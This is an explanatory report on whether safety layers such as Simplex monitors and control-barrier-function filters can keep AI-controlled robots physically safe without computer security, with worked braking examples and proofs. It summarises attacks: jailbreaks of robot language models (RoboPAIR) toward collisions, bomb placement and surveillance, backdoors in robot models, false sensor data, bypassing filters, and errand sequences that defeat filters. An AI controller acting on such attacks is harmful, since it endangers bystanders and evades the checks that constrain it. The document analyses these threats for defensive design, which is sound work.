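# Can a safety layer make an AI-controlled robot safe without computer security?

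## Physical safety, computer security and the parts of an AI-controlled robot

Machine-learned models control many newer robots. In some, a language model picks the next task from a list of skills. In others, a vision–language–action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, steers the arm. Nobody can list in advance everything such a model might command, so engineers often place a much simpler component, the safety layer, between the model and the motors. The safety layer blocks or changes commands that would hurt someone. The learned model is called the AI controller, and the safety layer's designers do not trust its output.

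The safety layer doesn't have to identify why a command is bad. If it can handle every possible command, it can handle the model's mistakes as well as commands that someone has tricked the model into giving. Whether this makes the robot physically safe without computer security depends on what "physical safety" and "computer security" mean, and on the rest of the machine.

### Two kinds of protection

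A robot is physically safe if it causes no unacceptable harm to people or equipment. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) formally defines safety as the robot and its surroundings avoiding an unsafe subset of their physical states. One such state might be an arm moving at full speed with a person inside its reach. The definition needs the word "unacceptable" because a robot holding a kitchen knife is never free of danger. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that may cause harm (here, the knife), from the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Safety work keeps the risk below a limit.

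Computer security is the protection of software, data and communications against deliberate interference. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it should preserve the availability, integrity and confidentiality of computers and the information in them, among other properties. NIST also reproduces a definition from an engineering standard, which describes it as protection against "intentional subversion or forced failure". According to NIST's *computer security* entry, "cybersecurity" has replaced the older term, and this report uses the two interchangeably.

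A robot with perfect computer security can still injure someone. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that computes a grasp from an outdated position estimate, which becomes dangerous when a hand enters the workspace. Every message in that robot may be authentic and every program the manufacturer's own. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) dates the first human death caused by a robot to 1979 and cites reports that attribute it to safety causes. Security can also fail without anyone being physically injured. An intruder can copy video from a home robot's camera for months while the robot keeps vacuuming as usual. Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. Whether or not a hacker was involved, this was a serious breach of privacy, but it injured nobody.

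Physical safety and computer security both require integrity. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard set of definitions published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, describes integrity as the absence of improper alterations to a system. For security, it reads "improper" as "unauthorized". Altering a robot's speed limit breaches integrity and can lead to a broken arm, while stealing its video stream breaches confidentiality but doesn't make the robot move. The danger from a loss of availability depends on the robot. An attack that freezes a factory arm may only delay production, but a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall on someone.

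Some writers do not separate safety from security. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, point out that a single Chinese word covers both, and they define the safety of AI-driven robots to include staying controllable under attack. Mayoral-Vilches draws safety as a larger circle with security inside it, and agrees with several earlier writers that nobody can guarantee safety without security. His better argument is that both fields need integrity, meaning a system free of improper alterations, and differ only in whether the threat to it is accidental or intentional. The diagram is weaker support because it makes security part of what "safety" means, so safety without security is impossible by definition, whatever is true of robots, whereas defining the two separately leaves the question open.

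### Faults and adversaries

A worn cable, a flipped bit in memory and a programmer's slip are faults. A fault does not aim at anything. An adversary looks for the worst case and then brings it about. (Avižienis and colleagues class attacks as "malicious faults", but the narrower, everyday sense of the word is more useful here.)

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* made the contrast between accidental faults and deliberate attacks famous. They studied cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of two to five messages by which computers identify each other, and found that well-known ones contained errors nobody had noticed for years. The protocols were hard to get right because an opponent could alter messages at will. They called a computer subject to ordinary bad luck "Murphy's computer" and one controlled by such an opponent "Satan's computer", which gives wrong answers at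 the most inconvenient moment. In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier adds that the adversary does this again and again.

In one of their cases, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without linking it to the account number. Random damage would almost never turn one customer's card into a working card for another customer's account, but criminals did this deliberately, and at least two trials followed.

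Many reliability calculations assume that parts fail independently, but an attacker can make them fail together. Suppose a robot has two sensors watching for people, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on the same day once in a million days on average. An attacker with access to both can make them fail at the same time, and can choose a moment when someone is standing next to the robot's arm.

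Testing has a similar gap. Gao and colleagues give the usual statistical bound, which is that after 50 trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5.8 per cent. The bound assumes that future runs resemble the trials, but an attacker can make them differ. The same survey describes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training and activated by a trigger, that made robot models carry out the attacker's chosen sequence of actions in 58.4 per cent of attempts on average. Without the trigger, a backdoored model may behave normally, so ordinary tests may not detect the backdoor.

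An accident and an attack can look identical in a single event. Feng and colleagues note that a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by laser, can fail in the same manner because of an attacker's pulse or an unlucky reflection. This is an argument for safety layers, since they can check a command without knowing who or what caused it. A safety layer that works for every possible command also works for any command an attacker could choose. But this argument covers only the command channel. On the other channels, designers usually assume conditions milder than the worst case, such as sensor noise within known bounds, a clock that keeps time, or a settings file that holds the numbers they put there.

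### What passes between the parts

Suppose someone asks a robot arm to put a cup on a table. The arm's sensors might be cameras, encoders that measure the angle of each joint, and a force sensor at the wrist. They deliver readings at different rates and delays, and each captures only part of the scene. For example, a camera image shows the cup's shape but leaves its weight uncertain. The readings travel over low-level wiring, such as a CAN bus, a shared line on which many devices exchange short messages.

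Software combines the sensor readings into a state estimate, which gives the best current figures for the arm's position and speed and for the locations of the cup, the table and any people. Because the estimate is computed, it can be out of date or inaccurate. Gao and colleagues warn that one stale estimate can mislead the planning software and the safety layer at the same time.

The AI controller receives the instruction, the images and often part of the state estimate. It returns a requested action, such as a gripper velocity or a short batch of joint movements. The controller may run outside the robot, because many of the models used are too large to run entirely on board, according to Sinha and colleagues. In that case, the robot sends sensor data to a data centre and receives commands back.

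The safety layer comes next. It takes the requested command, the state estimate and its own stored settings (speed limits, forbidden zones and a model of how the arm moves and brakes), and outputs the permitted command. Some safety layers compute this command with a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of its safe states. Gao and colleagues describe designs in which the AI controller proposes actions at a slow rate and a faster protective layer checks them. The check must be fast because a correct command can't prevent harm if it arrives after the arm has moved.

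The motor drives are the power electronics that turn the permitted command into current. Unless a drive can check the sender, it acts on any valid command it receives. The arm moves, the sensors measure the result, and the loop begins again.

An emergency stop should work even when that loop does not. Under IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, it generally either cuts power at once or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power. Either can still cause harm, because an arm without power may drop what it is carrying.

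A network inside and around the robot connects these parts, and programs on it commonly exchange messages through middleware such as ROS 2 (the second version of the Robot Operating System). One program publishes readings or commands under a named topic, and others subscribe to it. The robot also has an update path, which brings new programs, model weights and settings from the manufacturer's servers. The update path doesn't move the arm in ordinary operation, but depending on how the manufacturer built it, it can replace any of the parts that do.

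### The trusted base and the two claims

Security engineers call the parts of a computer that its protection depends on the *trusted computing base (TCB)*. NIST defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. A robot's trusted base is broader, consisting of the hardware, software, data and links that must work as designed for the safety claim to hold. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", so a part can be trusted without being trustworthy.

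The trusted base can be far larger than the safety layer. A limit on joint speed depends on an encoder, a comparison with a stored number, a clock, a drive and the wires between them. A rule that the arm must keep away from people may use an equally short comparison, but it also depends on the cameras, their calibration and the software that recognises a person, which may itself be a large learned model. Gao and colleagues note that a failure in shared memory, power supply or processor scheduling can disable the AI controller and its safeguards at once, so these are part of the trusted base too. The update path is also part of it if it can rewrite any of these things.

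With that term the disputed claim splits in two. In its strong form, the robot is physically safe whatever its software does. In its conditional form, the robot is physically safe whatever the AI controller does, if the trusted base is intact. Write *S* for the safe set, the states of robot and surroundings that the safety layer is designed never to leave, and *x(t)* for the actual state at time *t*. The conditional claim is then:

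> For every sequence of commands from the AI controller, if *x(0)* is in *S* and the trusted base is intact, then *x(t)* is in *S* for all later *t*.

The strong claim deletes the words about the trusted base and lets "every" range over the behaviour of all the software in the robot.

The strong claim is awkward because the safety layer is usually software. Taken literally, the claim covers a robot whose safety layer has gone wrong, so only something outside the software could make it true, such as a mechanical stop or a motor too weak to injure. Sinha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety can move from software into hardware. Gao and colleagues hold a version of the conditional claim. They say isolated safeguards reduce the reliance on a compromised AI processor, but only "within their trusted boundaries". The conditions they list for one common kind of safety layer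 are a safe starting state, a correct model of the robot's motion, feasible commands and consistent timing. These conditions concern physics and computation and don't mention intruders, but an intruder who breaks one of them voids the guarantee just as a fault would.

Mayoral-Vilches has to reject the strong claim, but he could accept the conditional one, because protecting the trusted base from attackers is a computer-security task. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans make them seem. They can still disagree about how much security work remains once a safety layer is in place, and whether the trusted base is small enough for anyone to do that work well.

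### Four levels of interference

The answer depends on what an adversary, or a fault, has reached. Four levels cover the cases:

1. **The AI controller sends bad commands and nothing else is touched.** The cause may be an honest error, a backdoor or a deceptive instruction. Gao and colleagues report that RoboPAIR, a method that rewrites instructions until a robot's language model accepts harmful ones, often succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts. The conditional claim covers this level by its wording.
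2. **The computer that runs the AI controller is compromised**, meaning that someone, or some program, without authority to change it now influences it. The intruder can send any command, as at level 1, but can also send it at any moment, withhold it, use up shared resources or try to reach other devices on the network.
3. **Sensor readings are false.** Engineers call the deliberate version false data injection. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that make a LiDAR register objects that do not exist or miss ones that do. The safety layer may then run exactly as designed and protect a situation that is not the real one.
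4. **Someone has altered the safety layer's program, settings or links.** The links are easy to forget. In one chain that Feng and colleagues trace, a false velocity command enters through the middleware, bypasses the decision-making software entirely and drives a motor beyond its safe range.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. An attacker can reach level 3 without passing through level 2, for example by pointing a laser at a sensor, which requires no password. The borders between levels also depend on the robot's design. If the manufacturer runs the safety layer on the same computer as the AI controller, an intruder at level 2 may be one step from level 4. A printed pattern that confuses the AI controller's vision is a level 1 problem as long as the safety layer relies on other sensors, but it can become a level 3 problem if both use the same camera to save money.

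## How a safety layer restricts an AI controller

A safety layer can overrule an AI controller in two ways. The Simplex architecture disconnects the AI controller and lets a simpler one drive, while a safety filter leaves the AI controller connected and adjusts its commands on their way to the motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats both as forms of run time assurance.

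A safety layer can also overrule a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's position and motion and a map of the terrain, but it did not have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

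### Simplex: handing over to a fallback controller

A Simplex system has an AI controller, a fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor must be verified too. In each control cycle, the system goes through these steps:

1. The AI controller requests a command, and the fallback controller computes one of its own.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the requested command would lead to.
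3. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe from that state, the monitor passes the request to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the AI controller and sends the fallback controller's command.

The safe set in step 3 must leave out every state from which a crash is already inevitable, even if the state itself is harmless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a test for this. Every state that the machine can reach before the next decision must be safe, and the machine must be able to recover from every state that it can reach at the moment of that decision.

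Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling at a steady 1.5 m/s towards a person who is standing still. Its fallback controller simply brakes, at 2 m/s². It takes 0.1 s from the sensor reading until the brakes act, and the robot must stop at least 0.3 m from the person. The distance at which it must start to react has three parts:

- the margin, 0.3 m
- the distance it covers during the reaction time, 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m
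- the braking distance, which is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.5625 m.

They add up to 1.0125 m. If the monitor switches at that distance, the robot stops 0.85 s later, 0.3 m from the person. If it switches at a smaller distance, the robot stops less than 0.3 m away.

A real monitor has to switch slightly earlier, because it checks only once per cycle. If it runs every 0.02 s and the reaction time doesn't already include that wait, the robot can travel another 3 cm between checks. The monitor also has to account for commands it has already let through. If the robot were accelerating at 2 m/s² when the reaction time began, it would cover 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m and reach 1.7 m/s. The total would then be 1.1825 m, compared with 1.0125 m for a robot at a steady speed.

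A safety layer also needs a rule for when to return control to the AI. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path on a pavement about 2 m wide. The AI controller learned to steer by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and the fallback was a conventional steering method. The monitor switches to the fallback if the state predicted for the next step lies outside the safe region. It switches back only if the predicted state is inside the region again and a minimum time has passed. Without that wait, the robot could switch rapidly between the two controllers and become unstable, even if each is stable alone.

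### From software upgrades to neural networks

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is one of the group's early reports. According to *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998), Simplex was designed to let engineers change control software safely while the system was running. The untrusted component was originally a new version of an ordinary program, rather than an AI.

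Sha published the general principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's slides of the same title, which summarise the paper, report Sha's conclusion that the key to reliable software is a simple and reliable core that can perform the critical functions, rather than having different teams write different versions in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

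Sha also illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a simple program checks the result. If the result is wrong, BubbleSort, a slow method that has been proved correct, sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. Robots are harder because a collision can't be undone, whereas a wrong list can be thrown away. The monitor therefore has to judge each command by its predicted result, which requires a model of how the robot moves.

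Learned controllers fit into this design easily because the monitor doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when they change that controller. This is a large advantage for a robot whose manufacturer replaces the AI model every few months. Testing the model itself is far less practical. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of testing to show that automated driving is acceptably safe.

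Phan and colleagues proved that a small rover with a Simplex system would never hit a stationary obstacle or run out of power. The second proof required two monitors to act together. When the rover's mission planner falls back to "return to the last charging station", its navigation software has to fall back too, because only the navigation fallback comes with a guaranteed limit on the energy used for the journey. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. They tested their design on a rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. (Another variant, Secure System Simplex, also looks for signs of an intruder.)

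The tests cover only the mistakes that one neural network happened to make, whereas a proof can also cover commands that nobody has tried.

### Safety filters: changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor can only accept a command or replace it, so in the braking example the robot continues at full speed and then brakes as hard as it can. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out motors and make passengers uncomfortable. A safety filter intervenes more gradually. It computes which commands are safe at that moment and sends the one closest to what the AI controller requested.

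To do this, it needs a mathematical model of the robot. Write *x* for the state, *u* for the command and a prime for a rate of change. Many machines fit the form

> *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*,

where *f* describes how the state changes without any command and *g* describes what the command adds. For the robot approaching a person, the state consists of the distance *d* and the speed *v*, and the command *u* is an acceleration. The model is then just *d*′ = −*v* and *v*′ = *u*.

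The safe set consists of all states for which a chosen function *h*(*x*) is at least zero. The obvious choice here is *h* = *d* − 0.3, but it doesn't work. Its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain *u*, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. A motor changes the speed at once but the distance only later. The solution is to include the braking distance in the function:

> *h* = *d* − 0.3 − *v*²/4.

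*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a general way to define a safety measure, *h*. The designer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and sets *h* to the smallest safety margin that would occur during it. For braking, *h* is the distance that would remain beyond the required clearance if the robot started braking fully now.

How fast may *h* fall? Ames and colleagues trace the first answer to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, the state never leaves the set if and only if *h* isn't falling at any point on the boundary, where *h* = 0. But a filter that acted only at the boundary would intervene at the last possible moment. Control barrier functions extend the rule to the whole safe set:

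> *h*′ ≥ −*αh*.

The designer chooses the positive number *α*. Far from the boundary, *h* is large and may fall quickly, but it may fall only slowly near the boundary and must not fall at all once there. The right-hand side need not be linear in *h*. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the linear version but notes that its results also hold for other increasing functions that are zero at *h* = 0.

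The filter now has a small optimisation problem to solve at each step. Given the requested command *u*_req, it finds the command *u* that

> minimises ‖*u* − *u*_req‖²
>
> subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*), with *u* within the limits of the motors.

The symbol ∇*h* stands for the slope of *h* in each direction of the state, so the left side of the condition is *h*′ written out. The whole problem is a *quadratic program*, meaning it minimises a squared distance under linear conditions, and computers can solve small ones very quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied such programs to cruise control, where a car has to keep its distance from the car ahead with limited braking force.

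For the robot, the program reduces to one line. Since *h*′ = −*v*(1 + *u*/2), the condition becomes

> *u* ≤ 2(*αh*/*v* − 1),

and the filter sends the requested acceleration or this upper limit, whichever is lower. To allow for the reaction time, it uses the distance that the robot will have when the command takes effect, which is 0.15 m less than the measured one. At a steady 1.5 m/s, *h* is then the measured distance minus 1.0125 m. With *α* = 2 per second, the limits are:

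| Measured distance | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5125 m | 1.5 m | 2 m/s² |
| 1.7625 m | 0.75 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 1.3875 m | 0.375 m | −1 m/s² (must brake at half strength) |
| 1.0125 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (must brake fully) |

If the AI controller keeps commanding 1.5 m/s, the filter starts to slow the robot at about 1.76 m, while a Simplex monitor would not intervene until about 1.01 m. Raising *α* to 10 moves the filter's first intervention to about 1.16 m, so designers use *α* to choose between an early, gentle correction and a late, hard one. With either the filter or the Simplex monitor, full braking from 1.5 m/s has to begin at the same distance.

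### Why the proof holds for every command

The proof that the filter works is short. Suppose the robot starts in the safe set, so *h*(0) ≥ 0, and the filter ensures that *h*′ ≥ −*αh* at all times. Multiply *h* by *e*^(*αt*), which is always positive, and take the rate of change of the product:

> (*h* *e*^(*αt*))′ = (*h*′ + *αh*) *e*^(*αt*) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so at any later time it is at least as large as it was at the start, when it equalled *h*(0). Dividing by *e*^(*αt*) gives

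> *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) *e*^(−*αt*) ≥ 0.

The state therefore never leaves the safe set. In the example with *α* = 2, if *h* is 0.75 m now, it will be at least 0.10 m one second from now, so the robot could then stop with at least 10 cm to spare beyond the margin.

The requested command doesn't appear in this proof. In the quadratic program, it appears only in the quantity that the filter minimises, so it affects which permitted command the filter picks but not which commands are permitted. The proof therefore holds whether the request came from a well-trained model, a confused one or one that an attacker has turned against the person in front of the robot. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) likewise describes the program as a filter for "any reference control signal".

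A similar argument works for Simplex, one cycle at a time. Suppose the fallback controller can keep the robot safe starting from its current state. The monitor accepts the AI controller's request only if the fallback could also keep the robot safe starting from the next state. If the monitor rejects the request, the fallback takes over and keeps the robot safe. Either way, the robot begins the next cycle in a state from which the fallback works, so the argument repeats. Hobbs and colleagues therefore state that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

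The short proof can still work when a malicious controller makes the final command jump suddenly. The theorem in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues requires the command to vary without sudden jumps as the state changes, mainly to ensure that the equations of motion have a unique solution. A digital controller usually holds each command constant until the next one, which also gives a well-defined motion. The proof then works provided that *h*′ ≥ −*αh* also holds between updates, because the robot's position and speed can't jump even if the commands do.

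In practice, a malicious AI controller still tests the safety layer differently from one that makes honest mistakes. A competent controller spends most of its time far from the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in the safety layer does no harm, but a malicious one can repeatedly drive the robot to the boundary and wait for such an error. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance shouldn't replace all confidence in the main controller. Although the guarantee covers every controller, their advice makes sense if the guarantee's premises can fail.

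### What the proof takes for granted

Apart from a safe starting state, the proof depends on six premises. The table marks a premise as an engineering question if physics or honest mistakes usually break it, and as a security question if it would rarely fail unless someone deliberately broke it.

| Premise | What it means for the robot | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The brakes really deliver 2 m/s² | Engineering |
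| True state | The person really is where the sensors place them | Both |
| A feasible safe command | The motors can always carry out some command that meets the condition | Engineering |
| Correct settings | The margin, the braking figure and the program are as the designers left them | Both |
| On-time execution | The brakes act within 0.1 s | Both |
| No other path to the motors | The motors obey the safety layer and nothing else | Mainly security |

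The safety layer needs a **correct model** of the robot. If worn brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 m to brake instead of 0.5625 m, so it stops 0.11 m from the person instead of 0.3 m. *h* was still positive, but it was calculated for better brakes. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances act on the robot, the guarantee can still hold for a relaxed version of the safe set. Engineers can compensate by making the original set smaller if they know how large the disturbances can be. Computer security wouldn't prevent someone from sabotaging the brakes or pouring oil on the floor.

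**A feasible safe command.** In the example, full braking always satisfies the condition because it keeps *h* constant. More complicated robots may not always have a safe command. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the safety condition can conflict with the motors' limits, which leaves the program without a solution. Engineers have to show that a safe command exists everywhere in the safe set, not only in the states that occur in normal operation, because a malicious AI controller can look for a state that they missed.

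**True state.** Dirt on a lens and a deliberate false reading can have the same effect on *h*. A wrong state can also make the safety layer itself dangerous. The F-16's system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit failed. Its designers therefore required it not to start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed, according to Hobbs and colleagues. This is a sensible response to a fault, but an attacker might be able to disable the protection just by making a subsystem appear to have failed.

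A safety layer needs correct settings, but some settings are supposed to change. An F-16 pilot can select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying or turn the safety system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots to trust the system. A robot's operators may want similar options. The designers must then decide who can use them, and the software must enforce that decision, which is a security task. A setting can also be wrong without any attack, for example if a technician types 20 instead of 2 for the braking figure.

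**On-time execution.** If the reaction takes 0.3 s instead of 0.1 s, the robot rolls an extra 0.3 m before it brakes, which uses up the margin, and it stops just as it touches the person. Nesti and colleagues warn that neural networks on general-purpose operating systems and graphics processors run with highly variable delays, so they give the monitor and the fallback controller a separate, protected part of the chip. An intruder can also create delays by keeping a shared processor or network busy.

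**The safety layer must be the only path to the motors.** In the equations, *u* is both the output of the safety layer and the input of the motors, so the proof assumes that they are the same. Whether they are the same on a real robot depends on the wiring and on who is allowed to send messages over it. A robot may have a manual mode for maintenance, a diagnostic port or a second program that can publish motor commands on the same network. An AI controller will rarely send a valid command through such a route by accident, but someone who wants to get around the safety layer will look for one.

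## Harm that a working safety layer still allows

Suppose that only the AI controller misbehaves and the whole trusted base is intact.

A robot can still hurt people when its safety layer is working. It may hit someone the layer was designed to protect, because the layer has no safe command left or because its settings suit a different situation. It may also cause harm that the layer was never designed to prevent, using only movements the layer correctly permits.

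### When a filter has no good command left

The braking robot's filter always had a safe command because its *h* included the braking distance. Such a function is much harder to find for a humanoid robot with many joints, so designers often use a simpler one. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, examine filters of this kind. They work with a safety index *φ* that is positive in danger, so *h* = −*φ* fits the notation used so far. For an obstacle at distance *d*, a required clearance *d*_min and motors that control acceleration, their function becomes

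> *h* = *d* − *d*_min + *k* *d*′,

where *d*′ is negative while the robot approaches and the designer chooses *k*, a number of seconds. One of the filters, the Safe Set Algorithm, does nothing while *h* is positive. When *h* is negative, the filter requires it to rise at a fixed speed *η*, the escape rate, so *h*′ ≥ *η*.

Take the wheeled robot again, at 1.5 m/s with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², and ignore its reaction time. Let *d*_min be 0.3 m and *k* be 1 s. Someone steps out from behind a door 1 m ahead, so *h* is suddenly 1 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.8 m. The AI controller wants to keep going, and the filter changes its command as little as possible, so the robot brakes just hard enough to meet the condition. The outcome depends on *η*:

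| Escape rate *η* | Braking required at first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1.6 m/s² | Hits the person after 1.2 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | Stops 4 cm away |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | Stops 19 cm away |
| 0.6 m/s | 2.1 m/s² | No permitted command exists |

Full braking would have stopped the robot 44 cm from the person, so the collision in the first row was avoidable. The filter met its condition until the impact, because *h* can rise while the distance shrinks. In the last row, the condition requires more braking than the robot can deliver, and the robot then does whatever its programmers chose for that case. Only escape rates between about 0.27 and 0.5 m/s work here, and a different speed or distance would change both limits.

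The proof in the previous section still holds, because it assumes that *h* is at least zero at the start. The collision that Bao and colleagues derive in their appendix also begins outside the safe set, with *h* below −*d*_min. But when someone comes round a corner, a robot that works among people may already be outside the safe set.

A filter can also run out of safe commands when the robot started in a safe state. Bao and colleagues show that whether a safe command exists depends on the robot's state, surroundings and motor strength, and on the safety condition, but not on the command requested. A malicious AI controller therefore can't defeat the filter with one extreme request, but it may be able to reach a state with no safe command through a series of requests that the filter permits. This is easier when there are several obstacles. For example, a robot arm between two people may be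 able to move away from either of them but not from both.

Some filters relax their safety conditions so that the computer can always find a command. They let the robot violate each condition by some amount and penalise the violation. If the penalty is low, the filter may accept a larger violation to stay close to what the AI controller requested. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) describes a method that avoids this by first finding the smallest relaxation that makes the conditions compatible, and only then considering the request. This is sensible when no command meets every condition, but the robot still violates its safety conditions.

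### Collisions after ordinary requests

Bao and colleagues considered attackers who could exploit these weaknesses without hacking anything. In one hypothetical case, a humanoid in a hospital takes requests from patients and visitors. While it is delivering medication, a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water, and its scheduler fits the errand in first. Either task alone would be safe, but after the errand the robot begins the delivery from a different posture, and its arm then moves too fast for the filter or reaches a position where the filter has no solution. The attacker has to know the filter, its settings, the obstacles and the robot's next task, but only makes requests that any user could make.

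The team tested seven filters: the Safe Set Algorithm, a control barrier function, a third method that requires the robot to escape faster when the violation is larger, and four relaxed variants. The tests used *SPARK* (2025), a collection of simulated humanoid tasks and safety filters that can also run on a real robot. In scenes with a single obstacle, the team found at least one harmful errand for each filter.

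In one case that closely matches the table above, the robot had to move its right arm around an obstacle in front of its chest. After the extra errand, the arm moved too fast for the configured escape rate. Raising the rate prevented the collision, but raising it further brought the failure back. At the higher setting, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle switched between the wrist and the elbow. The motors can't move both away equally fast, and the filter suddenly had no solution.

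The team then repeated one randomly chosen case for each of the seven filters on a real Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and reproduced every failure. These trials used only the upper body and stationary obstacles, partly because a collision could ruin a robot costing about $50,000.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how well its search program finds such errands. The figure is three times as many as random search in the abstract, but 1.86 times as many in the introduction. The results table supports the lower figure, with 3,277 successful attacks against 1,760. The table also lists 40 scenarios, while the text mentions 35. The percentages fit 40 scenarios, which at 125 trials each make 5,000 trials. An attack counts as successful if the robot either collides or gets stuck, so some of the 3,277 may be harmless standstills.

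The random search result is more worrying. It succeeded in 35.2 per cent of trials, so someone with no hostile intent could cause the same failure by asking for the wrong thing at the wrong time. The weakness is at least as much a safety defect as a security vulnerability, which is what Bao and colleagues call it. Passwords and encryption wouldn't fix it, because the person making the request is allowed to make it.

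The experiments don't show how common the problem is. The 35.2 per cent comes from scenarios that the team selected because an attack existed, and in the single-obstacle test they chose where to put the obstacle. If that test's distances are in centimetres, as labelled, the robot cleared the obstacle by less than 3 mm even without an attack. Bao and colleagues say that many scenarios have no successful attack and that they can't estimate the proportion. They also left out errors in the robot's perception, and they note that manufacturers don't yet ship these filters in humanoids by default.

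One proposed defense would forbid new requests from interrupting tasks that the robot has already scheduled. This would make an attack harder to time, but it wouldn't help if the schedule happened to put two tasks that are harmless on their own in the wrong order.

### Permitted movements, harmful plans

Even a filter that works perfectly covers only the hazards that someone wrote into its safe set, usually collisions and excessive force. Sinha and colleagues use the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that depend on what objects mean. For example, a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater. These actions use the same movements as serving lunch or tidying a room, so a filter that checks only for collisions and excessive force would allow them.

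Researchers first drew wide attention to deliberate versions of this problem with jailbreaks, instructions worded to get past a language model's refusals. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024) used their RoboPAIR method on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. They call the Go2 attack the first jailbreak of a commercial robot already in use. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), researchers have since used text jailbreaks directly on models that turn images and instructions into movements.

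*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested seven harmful requests based on the RoboPAIR work. The table shows which of these behaviours a motion filter would stop if it keeps the robot from hitting people or entering listed zones.

| Request | Would the motion filter stop it? |
|---|---|
| Collide with a person | Yes |
| Enter a dangerous area | Yes, if the area is in its settings |
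| Knock a shelf onto a bystander | Only if it also predicts how the shelf will fall |
| Block an emergency exit | No |
| Find an object that could serve as a weapon | No |
| Find the most harmful place for a bomb | No |
| Hide and watch someone | No |

The emergency exit is an awkward case for safety engineering. Standing still is usually the safe state that a robot falls back to, but here standing still is the harm. A fallback controller that responds to trouble by braking would leave the robot in the doorway. (Hiding and watching someone is mainly a breach of privacy, so a physical-safety layer may reasonably ignore it.)

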